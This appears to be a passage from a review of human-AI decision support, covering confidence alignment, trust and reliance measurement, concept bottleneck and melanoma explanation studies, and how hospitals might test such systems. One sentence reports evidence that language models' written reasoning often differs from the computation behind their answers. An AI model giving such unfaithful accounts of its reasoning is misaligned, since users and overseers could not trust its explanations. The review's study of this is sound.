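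These groups saw different cards, so the gain of 0.15 does not show what a developer could achieve by changing the model. The cards affected which rounds misled people and how often the AI contradicted them. In the better-aligned groups, the AI disagreed with more first guesses, which gave it more chances to help and to mislead.

The comparison between the repaired group and the least aligned group is cleaner, because both saw the same kind of cards and only the AI's numbers differed. The gain was 0.02, whether people started with the wrong colour or the right one. The evidence is strong only for people who started with the right colour. For the others, it favours an improvement by just 2.6 to 1. The researchers expect that finer bins or more data would increase the benefit. However, they calculated each bin's share from the true composition of the piles, which is less noisy than single outcomes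 and would not be available to a hospital.

In the preprint, the researchers also calculated how well the best monotone policy would have done in each group. It did slightly worse where alignment was lower, but the difference was barely noticeable and much smaller than the difference in people's actual results. The limit described by the impossibility theorem can therefore explain only a small part of the effect. People in the least aligned group did worse mainly for other reasons, one of which may be that good policies are harder to discover when the confidences conflict.

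### Learning when to rely on the model

*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies how alignment affects that discovery. In its setting, a decision-maker starts without a policy and learns the outcome after every decision. The decision-maker's regret is the total value lost to learning over T decisions, compared with following the best policy from the start.

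Without alignment, each combination of confidences may need a different decision, and experience with one combination reveals nothing about the others. If the person has H levels of confidence and the model has B, then in the worst case any learner's regret grows at least in proportion to

√(H · B · T)

Under perfect alignment, the learner needs only one cut-off for each level of their own confidence, and should decide "yes" when the model's confidence is above it. Every past case at that level shows how each possible cut-off would have done. A learner who always uses the cut-off with the best record so far has a regret that grows at most in proportion to

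√(H · T · log T)

The second expression does not depend on the number of values that the model's confidence can take. For 1,000 decisions, 4 levels of human confidence and 100 levels of model confidence, the first expression is 632 and the second is 166. With 10 levels of model confidence, the first falls to 200 and the second stays at 166. These figures leave out constant factors, so they are not predictions, but they suggest that alignment helps most when the model's confidence can take many values.

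Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the idea by replaying data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Learners that assumed a cut-off had lower regret than one that learned each combination separately, even in the least aligned card group. The exception was the income-guessing task, where the maximum alignment error was 0.67. The earlier paper reported 0.30 using coarser divisions of people's confidence, so the error depends partly on how researchers divide the scale. The cut-off works without perfect alignment because it requires only that, at each level of the person's confidence, the outcome becomes more likely as the model's confidence rises.

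All of these learners were computer programs. The results show that a learner can save effort by assuming a cut-off when the assumption roughly holds, but nobody has yet shown that people learn faster from a better-aligned model. The researchers suspect that participants in the card game would have learned when to trust themselves if they had played more than 24 rounds.

### When the user's confidence changes

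Using an AI system can change a person's confidence, which the repair treats as fixed. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted incomes for 40 cases on their own, then 40 with an AI system, then 40 on their own again. Their confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's confidence and stayed there after the AI was gone. The shift was smaller for people who learned immediately whether each answer was right.

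If doctors' confidence drifts in this way, "high confidence" no longer predicts the same share of tumours as when the hospital collected its data, so the displayed numbers go out of date. The hospital would have to keep collecting new judgements, all from doctors whose confidence the system had already influenced. A doctor whose confidence follows the model's also adds less information.

The drift can be useful when people are overconfident. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices judged how likely it was that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They practised with one of three displays from the same model, which was 94% accurate, and then worked without it. One display showed the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another showed calibrated probabilities, most of them close to 0% or 100%,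 and the third showed only the predicted category.

Only the cautious display improved people's own calibration. The average calibration error of the group that saw it fell from 0.063 to 0.041, where zero is perfect, while the other two groups hardly changed. Accuracy rose by about three or four percentage points in all three groups, so people who saw the cautious display probably learned to be less extreme in general more than they learned which cells were hard to judge. Still, the display that described the model best was not the one that helped its users most. Similarly, a repaired display's numbers suit the decision at hand but could be a poor guide for a trainee who will later work alone.

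### From the game to a clinic

The theorems cover one yes-or-no decision about one yes-or-no outcome. A doctor often has to choose among several diagnoses and treatments, and nobody has yet worked out the corresponding conditions for those choices. Some real decisions have no fixed set of options. The theory also assumes that the decision-maker knows how much each result is worth and wants the best average result. Those values are needed to set the threshold for treatment, though not to measure alignment, and a doctor and a patient may disagree about how bad an unnecessary operation would be.

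The repair also requires doctors to state their confidence before they see the model's number. This takes time on every case, and a hurried or careless answer would make the system use the wrong bin. A hospital may also never learn whether a patient it sent home would have benefited from treatment, whereas players in the card game saw the drawn card after every round. If the hospital records outcomes only for treated patients, the shares in the bins may be wrong for the rest.

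A clinical test could give the same doctors original numbers for some scans and repaired numbers for others, and compare their decisions with biopsy results. It would need many scans, because detecting a gain of 2 percentage points, as in the card game, takes roughly 8,000 decisions under each condition if doctors are right about 70% of the time.

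## Whether alignment leads to warranted trust in high-stakes decisions

A clinical trial can show that a system improves decisions on average. A doctor still has to decide how far to trust it with a particular patient, usually without knowing whether its answer is right. Shared concepts might help, because people can more easily judge an argument made in familiar terms. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should be able to build systems that reason as their users would with enough time and information, and that report this reasoning truthfully. They expect people to be more willing to rely on such systems in high-stakes decisions, and more justified in doing so. People could be willing to rely on a system without being justified, so the two claims need separate evidence.

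### The case for systems that reason like their users

Keswani and colleagues asked 150 people in the United States which of three imaginary, equally accurate systems they preferred. One could not explain its decisions. The other two explained theirs truthfully, but one reasoned in an unfamiliar way and the other reasoned as a thoughtful, informed person would. In 5 of 16 areas, including medical allocation, bail and military targeting, a statistically significant majority preferred the human-like system. People were least likely to have a preference for weather forecasting and scheduling meetings.

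The wording favoured the human-like system, since few people would choose reasoning that "can feel unfamiliar or foreign" over that of a thoughtful, informed person. The systems were also equally accurate, which removed the main reason to choose the less human-like one. In practice, the less human-like system may be more accurate, as AlphaZero is at chess.

The argument that alignment warrants trust assumes that people understand familiar reasoning more easily and can therefore better predict where a system will fail. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether familiar reasoning is easier to understand. The argument also requires truthful explanations, and they cite evidence that the reasoning that language models write out often differs from the computation behind the answer. Familiar reasoning can also hide errors. A doctor who mistakes old scars for tumours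 will see nothing wrong with a system that makes the same mistake for the same reason.

### How researchers measure trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on something that might fail, while reliance is behaviour, such as following a system's advice. A doctor may distrust a system but follow its advice because the hospital requires it, or trust the system in general but overrule it because of something in the patient's history.

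*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) uses a common definition of warranted trust as trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. If a doctor trusts a system because its interface is polished, that trust is unwarranted even if the system is good, because the doctor would trust a bad system with the same interface just as much.

Researchers often measure trust by asking people to rate it. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, note that evaluations of medical AI explanations often rely on such ratings or on final decisions, and less often examine whether users check the evidence. Researchers also commonly count how often people agree with the system. Benk and Sokol point out that researchers have used this count to measure both trust and reliance.

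It is a poor measure of either. Suppose a doctor is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and a model on 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

or 62% of cases, even if the doctor never looks at the model's answers.

The count also leaves out which answers people accept. In the next example, two doctors each see ten yes-or-no cases, and the model is right on seven of them.

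| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Agreement with the model | Doctor's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First doctor | 7 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 70% | 100% |
| Second doctor | 4 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 70% | 40% |

Agreeing with a model exactly as often as it is right doesn't show that a doctor's trust is well judged. Both doctors do this, but the first uses the model perfectly, while the second would do better by always following it. A more informative study records people's answers before and after they see the advice, and reports the results for right and wrong advice separately.

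### Clinicians who corrected a model's concepts

Furby and colleagues used agreement to study trust in their concept bottleneck model for skin disease. Twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right on 70% of the photographs. The clinicians saw its answer and concept values, and could correct any concept with a slider, which seven of them did.

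Clinicians agreed with the model 82% of the time when they corrected nothing. In the 32 cases where they made corrections, they agreed with its first answer 66% of the time. The model's real accuracy was 70%, so Furby and colleagues conclude that clinicians tended to trust it too much when they made no corrections, and that making corrections brought their trust closer to its accuracy.

These figures are weak evidence for that conclusion. As the example of the two doctors shows, how often someone agrees with the model can equal the model's accuracy whether they use it well or badly. The clinicians also chose when to make corrections, and someone who doubts a diagnosis is more likely to use the sliders. Their doubts may explain both the corrections and the lower agreement.

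After corrections, agreement with the model's final answer was still 66%. Furby and colleagues also report a rise to 78%, but that figure counts a match with any answer the model gave, before or after corrections. If a correction switched the model from one diagnosis to the other, a clinician who picked either would count as agreeing.

Accuracy was almost the same for clinicians who made corrections (78.6%) and those who did not (78.0%), but with only twelve participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Nobody diagnosed the photographs without the model, so the study can't show whether the model helped. If clinicians always chose one of the two diagnoses, their average accuracy and agreement with the model imply that they accepted roughly nine-tenths of its right answers and half of its wrong ones.

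The clinicians' corrections generally made the concepts more accurate but did not improve the model's diagnoses. In Koh and colleagues' original work, by contrast, simulated corrections had improved predictions. Furby and colleagues suggest that their model used the concepts differently from the clinicians. Another possible reason is that clinicians changed only two or three of the 22 concepts in a typical case. Nearly half of their changes looked more like tests of how the model would react than corrections.

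### Lay people with the same kind of model

In a second study by Furby and colleagues, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. The model predicted concepts, such as the total of the player's hand, from a picture of the cards and then recommended a move. One version recommended the best move 99% of the time. The other had learned aces and sevens from a different card design, so it misread some cards and was right 81% of the time.

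Seeing the concepts raised players' accuracy from 85% to 91% with the accurate version and from 78% to 81% with the less accurate version, and the overall improvement was only just statistically significant. Making corrections brought no significant further gain. Among people who could correct concepts but saw no saliency maps, those who made corrections with the less accurate version chose the best move 84% of the time, against 76% for those who did not. With the accurate version, those who made corrections did slightly worse than those who did not. Fewer than half of the players who could make corrections did so, and those who did may have differed from the others in skill or attention.

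People whose trust is warranted should trust a worse version of a model less, but agreeing with it less often doesn't by itself show that they do. Players agreed with the accurate version 80% of the time and with the worse one 75% of the time. Someone who ignored both versions would also agree more often with the accurate one, because good players and good models tend to choose the same moves.

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two larger studies with 705 lay people in total. They randomly assigned participants to work alone, with a model's answer, with the answer and six concepts, or with the answer and concepts they could change. Each participant judged ten items, and the model was wrong on two of them.

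In the first study, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent. They were right 76% of the time alone, 81% with the model's answer, and 83% when they also saw concepts, whether or not they could change them. The further gain from concepts could easily be chance. Concepts made more difference when the model was wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 45% of the model's wrong answers, compared with 32% for people who also saw concepts they could not change. This difference was barely significant (p = 0.047), but warranted trust requires this kind of result, because it shows people rejecting bad advice.

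In the second study, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow. From both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models help only if the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively use the controls. The last condition needs some caution because the researchers also compared groups after leaving out people who never used the controls, and those who remained may simply have been more careful. They had already excluded 38% of participants in the sparrow study for failing attention checks or repeatedly leaving the page, so the results may not apply to people who are busy or distracted.

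### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

The largest of these tests with clinicians come from melanoma research. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a system trained on images that 14 dermatologists had annotated. It learned to look for features dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge of a lesion, and it diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two.

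The researchers then asked 116 clinicians to distinguish melanomas from moles, first alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally also with the system's confidence and an explanation that named the features and marked them on the image. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on melanomas and accuracy on moles.

| | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
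| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

In the final round, clinicians' ratings of trust rose by 18% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12%. Their accuracy rose by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance. They also agreed with the system's wrong diagnoses more often. That increase could also be chance, but the data are compatible with a rise of as much as 11 percentage points. The system's diagnoses were no better in the final round, so the extra trust was warranted only if clinicians had trusted it too little before. That is doubtful, since they already agreed with nearly two-thirds of its wrong diagnoses.

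Chanda and colleagues also checked whether clinicians trusted the system more when its reasons matched their own. When both gave the same diagnosis, the correlation between trust and the overlap in reasons was only 0.09. It was 0.23 for melanomas and slightly negative for moles. Agreement on the diagnosis seemed to matter much more. Clinicians rated their trust at 7.6 out of 10 on average when they agreed with the system and 4.8 when they disagreed.

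The result for moles may come from a single annotator, who had explained most of the moles with the label "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that looks like a melanoma. This became the system's most common reason for diagnosing a mole, and many participants did not accept it. A system trained on dermatologists' concepts can thus learn one dermatologist's habits. Even so, the system's reasons overlapped with a clinician's about as much as two clinicians' reasons overlapped with each other.

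A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find that explanations improved decisions. In it, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, first with an AI system's diagnoses and then with explanations as well. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The researchers suggest several reasons why the result differed from the earlier study's, including a more accurate system, explanations limited to the feature the system was most confident about, and not asking dermatologists to rate their trust or confidence.

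The improvement was less than half an image per dermatologist, and some of it may have come from looking at the images twice, because the explanations always came in the second round. Eye tracking showed that dermatologists examined an image more when they disagreed with the system, with or without explanations, so disagreement itself may prompt people to check.

Both studies took place on screens, without the patient information that a dermatologist would normally have. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (2024) describes a test of another system on patients in several German clinics. The system had higher balanced accuracy than the dermatologists, but the researchers did not test how it affected the dermatologists' decisions.

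### Sharing reasons without sharing the decision

A system usually presents its reasons and conclusion together, so it is hard to know which of them people respond to. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then showed them advice from three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas.

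In one dilemma, someone must choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For a participant who cares more about other people than about achievement, the advice was:

- **Same decision and same reasons.** Go to the party, because being there shows that you care.
- **Same decision, different reasons.** Go to the party, because it shows competence and strengthens your reputation.
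- **Different decision, same reasons.** Stay at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

Participants chose which adviser they would ask about a similar dilemma. They chose the one that shared their reasons but not their decision 40% of the time, the one that shared both 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time.

The adviser that shared both people's reasons and their decision did not do clearly better than the one that shared only the decision, so a simple preference for shared reasons over shared conclusions does not explain the 40%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may like to hear an alternative that still appeals to their values. Some participants may also have agreed with the alternative, since the researchers inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire and did not ask what they would do.

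Participants then considered using the advisers for new tasks, and this time they could refuse all three. They refused in 12% of choices about consulting an adviser, 27% about letting one draft a message, and 38% about letting one act for them. The fairest comparison is between consulting and acting, because both covered the same six tasks, such as screening job applicants or responding to an apology. Among people who chose an adviser, preferences shifted towards the one that shared both their reasons and their decision, but no adviser was consistently preferred. People with stronger preferences between the competing values were more likely to refuse advice or drafting.

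All of these choices were hypothetical. Still, many participants would not let an adviser act for them, even though every participant could have chosen one built to match both their values and the decision those values favoured. They may have wanted to keep control or remain responsible for the result. Refusing may also be reasonable because an adviser that matches someone's values could still be incompetent.

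### The explanations people like

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested whether the explanations people prefer help them find mistakes. They had GPT-5, a language model, solve problems in arithmetic, logic and factual reasoning. They put its reasoning into six formats and inserted a single error into some of the explanations. Fifty people looked for errors and later chose the format they liked best.

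| Format | Favourite of | False alarms on correct reasoning | Errors located |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then the solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

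Plain step-by-step reasoning gave the best results in both tests. The most popular format, a plan followed by the solution, did much worse. People most often chose a series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, but it produced the most false alarms.

The gap in locating errors is large, but the other differences rest on very few people. Thirteen people chose the leading format as their favourite, and 11 chose plain reasoning. Each person judged each format only once in the error test, so the false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% correspond to about 2 people in 26 and 5 in 24. The study therefore shows that popularity is a poor guide to usefulness, but not that people generally prefer the worse formats. When Lim and colleagues asked people how much they would rely on each explanation, they rated plain reasoning highest.

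A developer who chose explanations by asking doctors which they liked could thus end up with a display that makes errors harder to find. Similarly, doctors may be pleased to see their own concepts on the screen without using them to check anything.

### Decisions without a known right answer

The accuracy tests above all depend on a known right answer. Benk and Sokol object that many important decisions have none, and that researchers have stretched the idea of calibrating trust too far. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog as a storm approaches. An AI system correctly identifies the left path as shorter, and the hiker takes it. The path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker was right to trust the system about distance, but perhaps should have waited, turned back or asked someone with more experience.

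Benk and Sokol borrow decision theory's distinction between small worlds and large worlds. In a small-world problem, such as choosing the shorter of two paths, the options and possible outcomes are known. In a large-world problem, people may not know all the options or what they want, and they may change their minds. The AI system may also change the user's goals, and with them the standard for judging its advice. People can also handle uncertainty without delegating to a system, for instance by following a rule or proceeding in small steps. Benk and Sokol want systems to help people work out their aims and options and decide how to choose, as well as recommend an answer.

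Benk and Sokol discuss several counterarguments. One is that people naturally judge decisions by results, and many would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success, however sensible the reasoning behind it. They accept that this makes their approach harder to adopt.

Benk and Sokol also consider the objection that calibration may just need a more precise definition. They cite Guo and colleagues, who define reliance using statistical decision theory, but reply that this definition assumes a known value for each outcome and a known best decision, which are available only in small worlds. They also cite Hullman and colleagues, who found that studies of AI-assisted decisions often fail to specify the decision problem fully, and who argue that studies without a decision-theoretic framework can describe what people did but cannot establish what they should have done. Benk and Sokol agree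 that this detail is often missing, but reply that requiring such a framework would exclude many of the decisions that matter most.

Medicine includes both kinds of problem. A biopsy can show whether a lesion is a melanoma, so a hospital can measure whether doctors trust a system appropriately on that question. Whether a frail patient should have an operation depends on what the patient wants from the time they have left. Benk and Sokol are right that counting correct answers cannot settle this. But Hullman and colleagues' point still matters, because a hospital needs some standard for deciding whether a system has improved such choices. Benk and Sokol suggest judging whether the process reflected the person's goals and used a suitable strategy, but they have not yet turned this into a test.

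### What a hospital should test

Where a right answer exists, a hospital should measure the accuracy of doctors and system together. For a yes-or-no decision this is

joint accuracy = m · a + (1 − m) · (1 − w)

where m is the share of the system's answers that are right, a is the share of right answers that doctors accept, and w is the share of wrong answers that they accept. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time and doctors accept 95% of its right answers. If they also accept 60% of its wrong answers, joint accuracy is 89.5%, slightly worse than the system alone. If they accept only 30% of the wrong answers, it is 92.5%.

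Doctors therefore improve on the system only if they catch more errors than they introduce by rejecting right answers. This becomes harder as systems become more accurate. With a classifier that is right 97% of the time, as in the X-ray study with lay people, rejecting just over 3% of the right answers would cancel the benefit of catching every error.

The hospital should compare this joint accuracy with that of doctors alone and of the system alone. To find out whether shared concepts help, it also needs a group of doctors who see the system's answers without the concepts. It should assign doctors to these groups at random, because those who choose to use the concepts may simply be more careful than those who don't. Doctors should answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards, as participants did in Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's experiment, where they guessed the colour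 of a card drawn from a pile.

To estimate w, the reliance on wrong answers, to within about 10 percentage points, the hospital needs roughly 100 decisions on wrong answers. If the system is right 90% of the time, collecting them takes about 1,000 decisions on ordinary cases. The hospital can save time by including extra wrong answers and then using the formula to calculate joint accuracy at the normal error rate. But doctors who see too many errors may become more suspicious than they would be in daily work.

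A further test would show whether the doctors trust the system because it is trustworthy. The hospital could give some doctors a deliberately worse version to use on old cases, with the same design and style of explanation. If they rate it as highly as the real one and change their answers to follow it just as often, their trust probably comes from the presentation.

The participants should be the doctors who will use the system. In the 2024 melanoma study, the clinicians most experienced in examining skin lesions under magnification gained most from explanations, while adding explanations reduced accuracy most among those who rarely did such examinations. The 2025 study found no link between the effect of explanations and years of experience, so a hospital cannot safely predict the effect on its own staff from either study. The doctors should also see the patient's history and work under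 their usual time limits. Some test cases should combine a wrong diagnosis with plausible concepts, because shared concepts are least likely to expose such errors.
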